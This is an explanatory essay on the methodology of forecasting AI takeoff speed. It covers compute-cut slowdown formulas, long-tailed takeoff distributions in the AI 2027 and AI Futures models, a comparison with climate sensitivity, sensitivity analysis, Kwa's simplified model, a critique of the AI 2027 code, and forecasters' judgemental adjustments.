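The forecaster attributes most of the interval's width to uncertainty about the current rate of software progress. The other important input is the elasticity of software progress to experiment compute, which the AI Futures Project estimated by polling AI researchers.

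The rate of software progress is evidence about β. If research effort grows 1.6x a year and software efficiency grows tenfold, then 1.6 times the effort is enough to sustain the same rate of improvement once software is ten times more efficient, so β is about 0.2. If the same growth in effort only doubles software efficiency each year, β is about 0.7, which means ideas get harder to find much faster as software improves.

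The 1.6x figure follows from the compute and labour growth rates used in the compute-freeze estimates. The next table combines it with Anson Ho's range of 2x to 50x a year for software progress. The table uses the formula, so it leaves out the recovery period.

| Software progress per year | β | *N* if ζ = 0.4 | *N* if ζ = 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 0.69 | 4.4 | 6.2 |
| 3x | 0.43 | 3.8 | 5.7 |
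| 10x | 0.21 | 3.2 | 5.1 |
| 50x | 0.12 | 2.9 | 4.9 |

Faster software progress reduces the slowdown from a compute cut, because the company can make up for more of its missing training compute with better algorithms. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* assumes that software improvements double training efficiency about every 4.5 months, or roughly 6x a year. That would put β near 0.26 and *N* at 3.3 or 5.3, depending on ζ.

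In this table, the rate of software progress has a smaller effect than ζ, which doesn't fit the forecaster's account of the simulation very well. The table's highest value is also only 6.2x, compared with 8x at the top of the interval. With ζ at 0.65, the formula reaches 8x only if β is about 2.6, and at that value a 1.6x rise in research effort would improve software by only 20% a year. The simulation probably allows for larger values of β or ζ than the table does. Some of its highest slowdowns may also come from runs in which takeoff covers too small a range of capability for the company whose compute was cut to recover fully.

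The bottom of the interval, a 3.5x slowdown, is impossible at ζ = 0.65, where the lower limit is 4.5x, so the runs that produce it must have an elasticity below about 0.54. A better estimate of how much research depends on compute would therefore help more than a better estimate of software progress in settling whether 3.5x is realistic.

Either input could fall outside its range. The AI Futures Project says that only some of the model's parameter values are based on empirical data and that the others are intuitive guesses.

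### What the interval leaves out

The model treats AI progress as one continuous training run that has been going on forever, so a company never has to start again. Real companies sometimes train a new model from scratch, and some capabilities may require it, for example because they depend on a new architecture. A company with a tenth of the compute would then have to rebuild its effective compute from zero at a tenth of the usual rate. The forecaster therefore thought a real cut would, if anything, slow progress more than the model implies.

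The 3.5x to 8x interval doesn't account for this bias, because every simulated run makes the same assumption. To include it, the forecaster would have to add an input for the share of takeoff spent training from scratch. Suppose this work takes up a quarter of the frozen company's time and the cut makes it ten times slower, while everything else becomes six times slower. The overall slowdown would be 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 6, or 7x. If training from scratch took up half the time, the slowdown would be 8x, the top of the published interval.

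Assuming an even cut could bias the estimate in the other direction. A real company could protect whichever use of compute mattered most, perhaps by cutting compute for automated researchers more than compute for experiments. It would then lose less than the model predicts. The forecaster assumed an even cut for simplicity, and the interval doesn't include uncertainty about that assumption.

The estimate also depends on the frozen company reaching the end of takeoff, since otherwise it has no takeoff time to compare. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* uses a separate model that rules out self-sustaining acceleration from software alone. In that model, growth in AI's time horizon is proportional to growth in compute, so progress eventually stops in any company that freezes its compute. If that model is right, both companies might stall before superintelligence, and "6x slower"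 would be meaningless for that milestone.

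## Long tails, split outcomes and runs that never finish

The feedback loop makes the distribution of takeoff durations lopsided even when the forecaster's uncertainty about the inputs is symmetric. When the returns to software research, *r*, are near 1, a small change in *r* can turn a takeoff of a few months into one that takes decades or stalls.

### How small differences compound

Successive doublings of AI's research speed-up show the effect. The AI Futures Project uses *b* for the length of each doubling divided by the length of the one before. Progress accelerates if *b* is below 1 and slows down if it is above 1. The table gives the total time when the first doubling takes one month.

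| *b* | 5 doublings | 10 doublings | 20 doublings | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.8 months | 3.2 months | 3.3 months | 3.3 months |
| 1.0 | 5 months | 10 months | 20 months | none |
| 1.2 | 7.4 months | 26 months | 15.6 years | none |

The three paths are hard to tell apart at first. The first two doublings take 1.7, 2 or 2.2 months, a difference of about two weeks. After ten doublings, the slowest path has taken eight times as long as the fastest, and after twenty it has taken 56 times as long.

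With *b* at 0.7, the total time stays below 1/(1 − 0.7), or about 3.3 months, however many doublings there are. In practice, the doublings would stop when software reached its limits. With *b* at 1.2, thirty doublings would take almost a century, and a simulation that stops in 2100 would record many such runs as unfinished.

The AI Futures Project calculates *b* from *r* with this formula:

*b* = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

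Davidson and Houlden's formula for doubling times has an extra factor, *p*, because they count doublings of software. At their median *p* of 0.3, the research speed-up doubles only once for about every three doublings of software.

Suppose a forecaster thinks *r* is equally likely to be 0.8, 1.0 or 1.2. Ten doublings then take about 25, 10 or 6 months. Raising *r* from 1.0 to 1.2 saves less than four months, while lowering it by the same amount adds almost fifteen. Over twenty doublings, raising *r* saves about one year, while lowering it adds about twelve years.

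### The AI 2027 forecast

The AI 2027 takeoff forecast has one of the longest upper tails of any published estimate. With a superhuman coder in March 2027 and no growth in training compute, Kokotajlo and Lifland give an interval that widens at each milestone:

| Milestone | Median date | 80% interval | Top of interval, years after March 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI researcher | July 2027 | March 2027 to March 2028 | 1 |
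| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | May 2027 to 2034 | about 7 |
| ASI | April 2028 | June 2027 to after 2100 | more than 73 |

The median moves by only four or five months at each step, while the top of the interval moves by years and then by decades. Nearly all of the interval's width comes from the last stage, where the 80% interval for human-only time runs from 2.4 to 1,000,000 years.

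Kokotajlo and Lifland measure that stage in jumps, where one jump is the improvement from a superhuman to a superintelligent AI researcher. They estimate that reaching ASI takes another 1.5 jumps, with an 80% interval of 0.3 to 7.5. Each jump requires the same number of doublings of all the research done so far. At median values, researchers have accumulated about 15 years of work before the first jump and 34 after it, so each jump multiplies the total by 2.25:

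human-only time = 34 × (2.25^jumps − 1)

This gives about 80 years for 1.5 jumps, close to the published median of 95, and almost 15,000 years for 7.5 jumps. The 2.25 is also uncertain. If people would have needed 25 years instead of 5 to get from an AI that matches a typical researcher to a superhuman one, each jump would multiply the total by about 12, and even 1.5 jumps would take 18,000 years. A run that draws high values for both inputs can therefore easily pass a million years.

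Part of this tail comes from a simplification. Kokotajlo and Lifland say they had no time to model uncertainty about the speed-ups, so the speed-up in the last stage always rises from 250 to 2,000, however many jumps the stage needs. They chose 2,000 by assuming that 1.25 jumps make research eight times faster. A run that needs 7.5 jumps still ends at 2,000, so its 15,000 human-only years take about 25 calendar years. If research kept speeding up at the same rate over all 7.5 jumps, the stage would take about seven weeks.

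Linking the two would move many runs from the slow end of the distribution to the fast end, though some long runs would remain. When each jump multiplies the accumulated work by 12, the extra research speed no longer makes up for the extra difficulty, and the stage can still last decades. Kokotajlo and Lifland think the million-year figure is probably too high, but they find it conceivable that software progress would slow dramatically before ASI if compute didn't grow.

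The 10% probability of "after 2100" also assumes that AI companies train with the same amount of compute for more than seventy years. Almost nobody expects that, so the figure does not mean ASI has a 10% chance of arriving next century.

The forecasts for the previous stage show how much the top of an interval can depend on who is forecasting. Kokotajlo and Lifland gave a median of 19 human-only years and a 90th percentile of 380, while three FutureSearch forecasters gave an aggregate median of 11.5 years and a 90th percentile of 27. The medians differ by less than a factor of two, but the 90th percentiles differ by a factor of 14.

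### Climate sensitivity

Climate scientists have already had a long argument about a feedback formula that produces an upper tail. Climate sensitivity is the eventual warming caused by doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. Without feedbacks, it would be about 1.2°C. But warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat, and warming also changes clouds and ice. If each degree of warming causes a further *f* degrees, the total is:

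1.2 × (1 + *f* + *f*² + …) = 1.2/(1 − *f*)

This is the same sum as the one for doublings that get shorter, with *f* in place of *b*.

Roe and Baker (2007), in *Why Is Climate Sensitivity So Unpredictable?*, showed that a symmetric bell curve for *f* gives a lopsided curve for warming. If *f* is centred on 0.65 with a standard deviation of 0.13, close to the values they used, the median warming is 3.4°C and the 80% interval is 2.3 to 6.5°C, which extends about one degree below the median and three above it. Roe and Baker concluded that learning more about the underlying processes would do relatively little to reduce the probability of very large warming.

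Hannart, Dufresne and Naveau (2009) disputed this in *Why Climate Sensitivity May Not Be So Unpredictable*, arguing that the conclusion came from the mathematical set-up, not the climate. The arithmetic supports them on the value of better evidence. Halving the standard deviation of *f* narrows the 80% interval to 2.8–4.5°C and cuts the chance of more than 8°C from about 6% to 0.1%, although the curve is still lopsided.

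A second criticism is of the formula itself, which gives infinite warming at *f* = 1. Zaliapin and Ghil (2010) pointed out in *Another Look at Climate Sensitivity* that the formula is a linear approximation, and that it stops being valid near *f* = 1 because the strength of the feedbacks changes as the planet warms.

The range eventually narrowed. In 2007, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gave at least a two-thirds chance that climate sensitivity was between 2 and 4.5°C. *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence* (Sherwood et al., 2020) put the two-thirds range at 2.6 to 3.9°C. It combined what scientists know about feedbacks with temperature records since the nineteenth century and evidence from ancient climates. The temperature records and ancient climates constrain estimates of the total warming directly, whatever the value of each feedback.

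Both criticisms apply to takeoff models. Better evidence about *r* would shrink the tail, and some of the most extreme runs come from using a formula where it no longer holds, as with the fixed speed-ups in AI 2027. But takeoff forecasters are in a worse position than climate scientists. Climate scientists put almost all the probability for *f* below 1, so they mainly need to estimate the size of a finite total. Plausible values of *r* lie on both sides of 1, so takeoff forecasters don't yet know whether the series converges. They also have no past takeoffs they could use to limit the total directly.

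### How the AI Futures Model splits

The AI Futures Model illustrates this uncertainty about which side of the threshold applies. If only research taste keeps improving after AI research is fully automated, *b* depends on how much more valuable a top researcher's experiments are than a median researcher's, how fast AI's taste improves as effective compute grows, and how fast ideas get harder to find.

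Lifland's median parameters give a *b* of 1.2, but individual runs fall on both sides of 1. The AI Futures Project found that doublings get faster in 38% of runs. In 17% of all runs, progress speeds up at least as much as AI 2027 assumed, with *b* below about 0.7, and in 21% it accelerates more gently. In the other 62%, taste alone can't sustain acceleration.

The 0.7 is approximate. AI 2027 used an *r* of 2.77 in one part of its calculation and 1.56 in another, which correspond to *b* values of 0.64 and 0.78. In the newer model, *b* also can't fall below 0.5, though even at that value an endless series of doublings would take only twice as long as the first doubling.

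The model in the same analysis also gives a 38% probability that the time from a superhuman coder to ASI is as short as AI 2027's median, about one year. This figure matches the 38% for accelerating doublings only by coincidence. It includes growth in compute and further progress in coding automation, while the figure for accelerating doublings excludes both.

Runs with *b* above 1 don't necessarily have slow takeoffs, because compute keeps growing in the full model. To see how much this can matter, suppose growing compute would by itself double the research speed-up once a year, and add this to the earlier example:

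| *b* | 20 doublings, fixed compute | 20 doublings, growing compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3.3 months | 3.2 months |
| 1.0 | 20 months | 18 months |
| 1.2 | 15.6 years | 7.1 years |

Growing compute barely changes the accelerating path, which ends before much new compute arrives. It shortens the slow path by more than half, because no doubling can now take longer than a year. Very slow runs therefore move towards the middle of the distribution, and fewer of them stall.

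The AI Futures Project describes its newer results as less "binary" than AI 2027's, with less probability on both very fast and very slow takeoffs. After what it calls a shallow investigation, it attributes this mainly to growing compute. But growing compute can explain only the lower probability of very slow takeoffs, since more compute speeds up every run. The lower probability of very fast takeoffs comes mostly from the newer model's less optimistic estimate of how quickly research taste improves.

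In some runs, AI progress still slows so much after research is automated that reaching ASI depends on further growth in compute. The model's developers suspect that it produces too many takeoffs longer than ten years because it leaves out AI's effects on hardware and the wider economy.

How fast AI improves at research taste affects takeoff speed more than any other parameter, according to Lifland's comparison of his settings with Kokotajlo's, which the AI Futures Project published in 2026. Kokotajlo's median value was 3.0 and Lifland's was 2.1, a 30% reduction that is well within reasonable disagreement. Using Lifland's value in Kokotajlo's version, with no other changes, lengthened the time from an Automated Coder to ASI by 75%, from 1 year to 1.75 years.

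The split also depends on when takeoff starts. The 17% rises to 35% among runs that reach a superhuman coder in 2027. The AI Futures Project (2026) announced in November that it now expects the intelligence explosion in 2027, which makes that subset more relevant than the full set. However, both percentages predate the current version of the model.

### When the median falls in a gap

A median and an interval describe a distribution well if most of the probability is near the middle. But a model with a feedback loop can produce many fast runs and many slow runs, with few in between. Suppose that, out of 100 runs, 48 finish within a year, 4 take between one and ten years, and 48 take longer than ten. The median falls between one and ten years, but a plan designed for a takeoff of that length would suit only 4 of the 100 runs.

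The median is also unstable in this case. If a slightly different range for *r* moves three runs from the slow group to the fast one, the median drops below one year. If three move the other way, it rises above ten. Either shift changes the forecast by only three percentage points, but a reader who sees only the medians would think the forecaster had completely changed their mind. The 80% interval would hardly move, since it covers both groups and the gap between them.

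The mean isn't a useful summary here, because it is infinite if some runs never reach the end milestone and can be infinite even when every run finishes. In AI 2027's last stage, the number of jumps has a lognormal distribution and the human-only time grows exponentially with the number of jumps. Very large numbers of jumps are rare, but the time they require grows faster than their probability falls, so the mean human-only time is infinite. A forecaster could still calculate a mean from 10,000 runs, but it would depend mostly on the few longest runs and could be many times larger in a repeat simulation.

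Even without those extreme runs, the tail would dominate the mean. At least 10% of the AI 2027 runs take more than 73 years. They alone add more than seven years to the mean, while the median is about one year.

### Counting the runs that don't finish

Every simulation has to stop somewhere, and leaving out the runs that haven't finished by then biases the results towards fast takeoff. Take the ten durations used earlier to explain percentiles:

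0.4, 0.6, 0.9, 1.3, 1.8, 2.4, 3.5, 5, 9, 30

The median is 2.1 years. If the simulation stopped after four years and the forecaster dropped the three unfinished runs, the median of the remaining seven would be 1.3 years, and the longest takeoff in the results would be 3.5 years.

The forecaster can avoid this by keeping the unfinished runs in the list as "more than four years". The fifth and sixth values are still 1.8 and 2.4, so the median is still 2.1 years. The top of the 80% interval becomes "more than four years", which is less precise than a number but correct. Kokotajlo and Lifland likewise gave the top of their interval as after 2100.

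The published durations from Davidson's Full Takeoff Model leave out the 11% of runs that hadn't reached full automation by 2100. Counting all of those runs as longer takeoffs would raise the median from 2.9 years to about 3.5, assuming a roughly lognormal distribution. The interval would then have no numerical upper end, because more than 10% of runs would be unfinished.

That calculation probably overcorrects. Some of the missing runs may not have reached 20% automation by 2100, so they shouldn't be counted as long takeoffs. Others may have started so late that even a moderately fast takeoff would run past the cut-off. A forecaster should therefore count the runs that never started separately from those that started and didn't finish. It also helps to follow every run that starts for the same number of years after its own start. Otherwise, a run that starts in 2095 appears in the results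 only if its takeoff lasts less than five years.

Along with the median and interval, the forecaster should report the share of unfinished runs, the date or duration at which the simulation stopped, and the probability of each kind of outcome. Lifland's December 2025 figures for the time from an Automated Coder to ASI show what these probabilities can add:

| Time from Automated Coder to ASI | Model output | Lifland's adjusted view |
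|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 26% | 30% |
| 1 to 3 years | 17% | 30% |
| Over 3 years, or never | 57% | 40% |

The model gives less probability to a takeoff of one to three years than to one of under a year. Lifland's adjustment barely changes the chance of a takeoff under a year but almost doubles the chance of one between one and three years. He expects AI's effects on hardware and the economy to complete the takeoff in many runs where software progress alone is not enough. His median moves from above three years to below it, but the median alone doesn't show that most of the probability added below three years is in the one-to-three-year range.

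The bands should be based on the length of takeoff, since that determines how much time people have to respond. The probability that doublings get faster is worth reporting separately, so other forecasters can see which assumption to dispute. But it can't replace the bands, because a run with *b* slightly below 1 may still take years if its first doubling is slow, and one with *b* slightly above 1 can reach ASI within months if research is already fast when takeoff begins.

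## Testing the interval against other assumptions and other models

The median, the interval and the probability bands all come from one set of ranges and equations. A forecaster can test them by changing the ranges, then changing the equations, and finally comparing the results with other people's models.

### Changing one input at a time

The simplest sensitivity analysis is to set one input to its 10th percentile and then its 90th, holding the others at their medians, and record how much the takeoff estimate changes. Repeating this for each input ranks them by their effect on the estimate. An input that changes the estimate by a month can keep its rough range, while one that changes it by five years deserves more research.

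The same exercise can show why two forecasters disagree. Kokotajlo went through an older forecast by Cotra, replacing her settings with his own. The biggest cause of their different dates was their disagreement about how much compute it would take to train AGI.

That input also matters a lot for takeoff speed. In the Full Takeoff Model, Davidson's median for it was 10³⁶ FLOP with the algorithms of 2020. He also gave the probabilities he would hold if his median were 10³¹, which is a hundred thousand times less:

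| Takeoff shorter than | Median requirement 10³⁶ FLOP | Median requirement 10³¹ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 25% | 40% |
| 3 years | 50% | 70% |
| 10 years | 80% | 90% |

The change cuts Davidson's median takeoff from three years to about a year and a half. He gives two reasons in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). If AGI is only a few orders of magnitude beyond today's largest training run, the distance from 20% to 100% automation can't be larger than that. Companies would also have more room to increase their largest run's share of the world's chips, and such increases drive many of his fastest takeoffs.

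One commenter on Davidson's work guessed that most AI safety researchers would put the requirement within a factor of 100 of 10³¹, so 10³¹ isn't an extreme value to test.

A weakness of changing one input at a time is that the result depends on the values of the other inputs. The Full Takeoff Model has a setting for how much research gains from more people working in parallel. A reviewer lowered it from 0.7 to 0.1, which makes extra researchers much less useful. With the other inputs at Davidson's best guesses, this delayed full automation by five years, from 2040 to 2045. Kokotajlo tried the same change and got a delay of three years with his own preferred settings and two years with the model's "aggressive" ones.

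### Splitting the variance among the inputs

Variance-based sensitivity analysis lets all the inputs vary at once. It asks how much of the spread in the results would disappear, on average, if somebody revealed the true value of one input. The usual measure is the first-order Sobol index, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol:

share due to an input = variance of the average result at each value of that input / variance of all results

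A forecaster can estimate an input's share of the variance from existing runs. With 10,000 runs, the forecaster sorts them by the input's value, splits them into 50 groups of 200, and averages the results within each group. The input's share is roughly the variance of those 50 averages divided by the variance of all 10,000 results.

For example, suppose that in the formula for the slowdown from a tenfold compute cut, the elasticity ζ is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.65, and the difficulty exponent β is equally likely to be 0.12 or 0.69. The four possible slowdowns are 2.9x, 4.4x, 4.9x and 6.2x. Learning ζ would move the expected slowdown to 3.7x or 5.6x, and learning β would move it to 3.9x or 5.3x. ζ accounts for about 65% of the variance and β for about 35%. Their interaction accounts for almost none, so changing one input at a time would have worked well here.

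It works badly when an outcome needs two things to happen together. Davidson and Houlden's chance of ten years of AI progress in one year is like this. By one reader's rule of thumb, it takes limits at least 11 years of progress away (a 50% chance) and *r* above 1.5 (about 40%). The variance then splits as follows:

| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Distance to the limits, alone | 25% |
| *r*, alone | 37.5% |
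| The combination of the two | 37.5% |

A forecaster who started with limits 8 years away and *r* at 1.2, then changed one input at a time, would never see a run reach ten years. The forecaster would wrongly conclude that neither input matters, when the two together determine the outcome.

To catch this, forecasters also report a total-effect index, which is an input's own share plus the shares of all combinations that involve it. Here it is 62.5% for the limits and 75% for *r*. The totals add up to more than 100% because both include the combination.

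Variance is a poor measure for durations when a few runs last for centuries or never finish. Analysing the logarithm of the duration, or a yes-or-no outcome such as "finished within three years", is safer. Dividing the uncertainty among the inputs also becomes ambiguous when they are correlated, because knowing one gives information about the others.

### A model with eight parameters

In February 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR published an alternative to the AI Futures Model that has 8 parameters instead of 33 and took him about 15 hours to build. He built it partly because the larger model is sensitive to a single parameter, the "doubling difficulty growth factor". This parameter sets how much longer or shorter each doubling of AI's time horizon takes than the one before. Kwa found that changing this parameter could move the date of an Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

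The reason is the same compounding that makes takeoff durations so lopsided. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each one takes 10% less time than the last, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months. If each takes 5% less time, this takes 90 months, and if every doubling takes the same time, it never happens.

The size of the effect again depends on the other inputs. In the AI Futures Project's December 2025 update, Kokotajlo reported that making every doubling equally long in his own settings delayed the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034. When he also used the faster doubling time of about four months seen in recent models, the date was 2030.

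Kwa's model doesn't use time horizons. Its main equation is:

research output = (*L* / (1 − *f*))^α × *C*^ζ

*L* is human labour, *C* is compute and *f* is the share of AI R&D tasks that AI can do. People work only on the tasks that AI can't do, so when *f* is 90%, each remaining task gets ten times as many people. Research output improves software according to the usual law, with difficulty exponent β. As effective compute grows, *f* rises along an S-shaped curve that approaches but never reaches 100%.

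The median date for 99% automation of AI R&D is 2032 (late 2032 in METR's summary, mid-2032 in its list of findings). In Kwa's sensitivity analysis, only two inputs move the date much. One is β, although a value of 0.9, near the top of his range, still gives a median of 2034. The other is how much more efficient software has to become to raise automation from 50% to 73%. His range is about 4.5 to 67 times, and the median reaches 2036 only when the figure passes 37. The relative importance of labour and compute has little effect, because AI is adding labour quickly and compute is growing quickly too.

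Kwa concluded that the larger model's results are fairly robust to simplification. This is good evidence that its forecast of automated AI research in the early 2030s doesn't depend on its 25 extra parameters. It is weaker evidence that the date is right, because Kwa took his ranges from other timelines models and from asking around, and his path for compute after 2030 approximates the one in the AI Futures Model. He also chose several conservative assumptions, so his median is probably biased late.

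The small model can't replace the large one for takeoff, because it doesn't model research taste separately. At the middle of Kwa's ranges, growth in compute multiplies research output about a hundredfold by 2035, while automation multiplies it only about fourfold. Kwa acknowledges that progress could be much faster if AI became far better than people at choosing experiments.

Extra detail therefore helps when it could change the forecast, and harms when it adds a number that nobody can estimate. Including research taste in a model has both effects. A forecaster could reasonably use the small model to check when takeoff starts, but would need something like the large one to estimate how long it lasts.

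### Switching parts of the model on and off

Varying the inputs can't reveal a mistake in the equations. To find out how much the equations matter, a forecaster can add or remove one mechanism at a time. Davidson reports what happened to his estimate as he built up the Full Takeoff Model:

| Version of the model | Takeoff, in years |
|---|---|
| Simple arithmetic with human effort only | 8 |
| Human investment in more detail, with bottlenecks | 12 |
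| AI speeds up research and economic growth | 5 |
| Inputs drawn at random (median) | 4 |
| AI research may be easier to automate than other work (median) | 3 |

The first three rows all use his best guesses, so their estimates of 8, 12 and 5 years differ because the equations differ. The fourth row is lower because a low training requirement for AGI rules out a large gap between 20% and 100% automation. Drawing the inputs at random and excluding the impossible combinations cuts the median gap from 4 to 3.3 orders of magnitude.

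This table is also useful to readers who disagree with Davidson. Someone who thinks AI won't speed up research can see that the estimate without that speedup is about 12 years, and can still use the rest of the model.

### How the AI 2027 forecast moved by up to five years

The best-documented example of structural uncertainty is the change from the AI 2027 timelines model of April 2025 to the AI Futures Model of December 2025. The forecast date for full coding automation became three to five years later. The AI Futures Project says changes to the modelling affected its views more than new evidence did.

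With every input at its median, one version of the old model gave a superhuman coder in January 2027 and the new model gave December 2031. The project breaks the five years down roughly like this:

| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before it fully automates coding | 2 years |
| Updated parameter values | 1 year |
| Slower growth in compute and staff | 1 year |
| Experiment compute included as an input to research | 1 year |

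The shift is only 3.25 years from the old model's other version, in which the time horizon keeps doubling at a constant pace. Updated parameter values account for a year of shift, of which 0.6 years came from AI's time horizon growing more slowly than the old parameters had predicted.

The two-year delay in the first row had two causes. One was that the old model left out diminishing returns, an omission its developers hadn't noticed. If AI permanently doubled research effort, the old model made software improve twice as fast forever. In a model where ideas get harder to find, the extra effort soon runs into harder problems. With β at 0.3, the same doubling makes software about ten times more efficient than it would otherwise have been, and the lead then stops growing. If software normally improves tenfold a year, the company gains one year, however long it keeps up the extra effort.

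The other cause was that the old model gave much higher values than the new model does for AI's effect on research between the present day and the superhuman coder. A bug in how the old model interpolated these values accounts for about half of the difference, and the choice of an optimistic interpolation method accounts for the rest.

The new model gives a 9% chance that a superhuman coder arrives before the old model's median date, so the old median falls just outside the new model's 80% interval. No sensitivity analysis of the old inputs would have predicted this, because every run contained the same mistakes.

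New data can also move a forecast a long way, even if the equations stay the same. The Full Takeoff Model originally predicted AGI in about 2040 with Davidson's settings. Compute and algorithms then improved faster than he had expected. According to the AI Futures Project, updating the model for this progress gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

### Four tests from a critic

In mid-2025, before that revision, a computational physicist read the code of the AI 2027 timelines model and published a long critique of it. The critique concerned when a superhuman coder would arrive, not the speed of takeoff, but a forecaster could apply the same tests to any takeoff model.

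An absurd input can show whether a forecast responds sensibly to its assumptions. In half of the model's main scenarios, each doubling of the time horizon took 10% less time than the last, so the horizon became infinite on a date that didn't depend on its starting value. When someone changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the simulation still gave a median date of 2035, with the most likely date in mid-2026. The original model also included no uncertainty about the 10%, although it was one of the numbers that most affected the forecast.

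One test is to run the model backwards and compare the result with other estimates. The formula for AI's effect on research implied that AI progress in 2025 was about 66% faster than in 2022. One of the forecasters had estimated that AI tools were making algorithmic progress only 3% to 30% faster. The December revision lowered the model's speed-ups for the years before a superhuman coder.

One way to test the interval is to fit a different curve. The critic fitted two curves, each with three parameters, to the same 11 measurements of AI's time horizon. Both fitted about equally well, but one gave an infinite time horizon by 2030 and the other gave a horizon of a few months.

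Tracing a forecast's inputs through its code can show whether the data affect the result. In one forecast, the published method included fitting a curve to scores on a benchmark of AI research tasks, but the code never used the curve. The forecasters had instead typed in their own dates for when AI would reach the top human score.

Lifland checked the critique for factual errors before it was published. He accepted some of its points and disputed others that concerned method. He said the fitted curve had informed his estimate of the date, and he agreed to make the description clearer. When the critic questioned a graph that people were sharing as the model's prediction, Lifland compared it with actual runs and agreed that it wasn't representative. A later version of the model gave the 10% a range and moved the dates back by a year or two. The critic also had to withdraw a claim that the write-up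 had omitted a parameter.

They still disagreed about whether such a detailed model was worth building. The critic argued that with so few data points, a more complicated model is often worse. The AI Futures Project defends modelling on the grounds that forecasters have to weigh many considerations anyway, and a model lets other people see how they did it. The critique supports that defence to some extent, since nobody can run an intuition backwards or find a bug in it.

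The critic was right that the model's output deserved less trust than many readers gave it. But rejecting the model doesn't imply a later date. The critic drew six curves that someone could plausibly defend, and on these the superhuman coder arrives anywhere from less than a year away to never. Anyone who agrees with the critique should have a wider interval than the AI 2027 forecasters, with plenty of probability on early dates as well as late ones.

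### A model that ties progress to compute

In all the takeoff models so far, AI researchers can speed up software progress. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* rules this out by assuming that only experiment compute matters for software research, so a million extra AI researchers would add nothing. The paper acknowledges this assumption and says its forecasts would hold only until a software-only acceleration began.

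The argument has three steps:

1. AI's time horizon grows in proportion to the combined growth of training compute and algorithmic efficiency.
2. Ideas get harder to find, so algorithmic efficiency can keep growing at a steady rate only if experiment compute also grows steadily. The two growth rates are proportional in the long run.
3. Training compute and experiment compute grow together, so the growth rate of the time horizon is proportional to the growth rate of compute.

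If compute doubles half as often, the time horizon does too. To test part of this, the researchers compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. With the algorithms held constant, ten times the training compute made the time horizon about 2.8 times longer. The relationship was nearly linear on a logarithmic scale, though it levelled off slightly for the largest models.

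The researchers then applied the model to OpenAI's own projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. Under these projections, AI that can do month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and AI that can do them 80% of the time is delayed by seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them happens after compute growth slows.

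The results are very sensitive to that slight levelling-off. Allowing for it improves the fit only a little, from 0.949 to 0.972 on a scale where 1 is a perfect fit. But it increases the delay to week-long tasks, at 50% reliability, from two years to seven.

For a compute restriction, it is important how far this model differs from those that give more weight to labour. The next table compares its estimate of the eventual slowdown in AI progress under a compute freeze with a hand calculation by the AI Futures Model's developer. The figures ignore any contribution from AI researchers. Growing "half as fast" means, for example, doubling each year instead of quadrupling.

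| Model | Compute grows half as fast | Compute stops growing |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's freeze calculation | 1.7x slower | 6.7x slower |
| Slowdown paper, with human labour added | 1.8x slower | 10x slower |
| Slowdown paper, compute only | 2x slower | growth falls towards zero |

The paper gives the effect of halving compute growth with and without human labour, and the other figures follow by arithmetic. The models' predictions for a mild restriction are nearly the same, so observing a mild slowdown would provide little evidence about which model is right. Their predictions for a freeze are very different. The gap between the models is even wider if AI researchers can make up for missing compute.

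A one-off cut in compute has a different effect in the compute-only model. If a company loses 90% of its compute and then resumes its normal growth, its delay eventually equals the time compute takes to grow tenfold. At 3x a year, that is about two years for every milestone. The July 2026 estimate of 6x assumes that compute stays at the lower level, so the two results are not directly comparable.

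The compute-only model relies on the time horizon and compute both having grown at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, but Kokotajlo pointed out in the AI Futures Project's update that time horizons seem to have grown faster since 2024. He thought this was most likely because companies were rapidly increasing the compute they used for reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, and he thought they couldn't keep increasing it at the same pace. Compute would still be the main driver under that explanation, but the paper's steady ratio between total compute growth and time-horizon growth would be unreliable for predicting the next few years.

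### Adjusting the result by judgement

After these tests, a forecaster usually has a list of problems that the simulation doesn't cover. Most forecasters adjust the final distribution by hand to account for them.

Davidson kept his median almost the same and made the interval much wider:

| Percentile | Simulation, in years | Davidson's own view, in years |
|---|---|---|
| 10th | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 20th | 1.2 | 0.8 |
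| 50th | 2.9 | 3 |
| 80th | 7.6 | 10 |
| 90th | 12.5 | 20 |

It is possible to work out how much model error this allows for. On a logarithmic scale, independent errors combine like this:

σ² of the final view = σ² of the simulation + σ² of the model error

The rule for converting an 80% interval to σ gives 1.07 for the simulation and 1.64 for Davidson's own view. The model error therefore has a σ of 1.24, so he acted as though his model would typically be wrong by a factor of about 3.5 in either direction.

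The AI 2027 revision was about that large. In the old model's median run, the superhuman coder arrived less than two years after April 2025. In the new model's median run, it arrived almost seven years after the same date, a factor of 3.8. One revision isn't enough to calibrate anything, and this one concerned a start date rather than a takeoff, but it does suggest that a forecaster who allows for no model error is overconfident.

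Lifland shifted his distribution towards faster takeoffs instead of just widening it. He raised the probability of a takeoff under one year from 26% to 30%, and of one under three years from 43% to 60%. The second change moves his median below three years, to about two if the probability between one and three years is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. His reasons for a faster takeoff included AI's effects on hardware and the economy, and he also expected companies with vast amounts of AI labour to move towards research that needs less compute. He considered these reasons stronger than the opposing one, which was that unknown mistakes in the model would, on balance, make takeoff slower than predicted.

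He adjusted the start date in the opposite direction. He moved the model's median for an Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, and the 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085, because he was worried about shortages of training data and errors he hadn't found. The same instinct had led him to predict 2030 for a superhuman coder when the AI 2027 model's estimate was December 2028, and he later thought his own date looked better.

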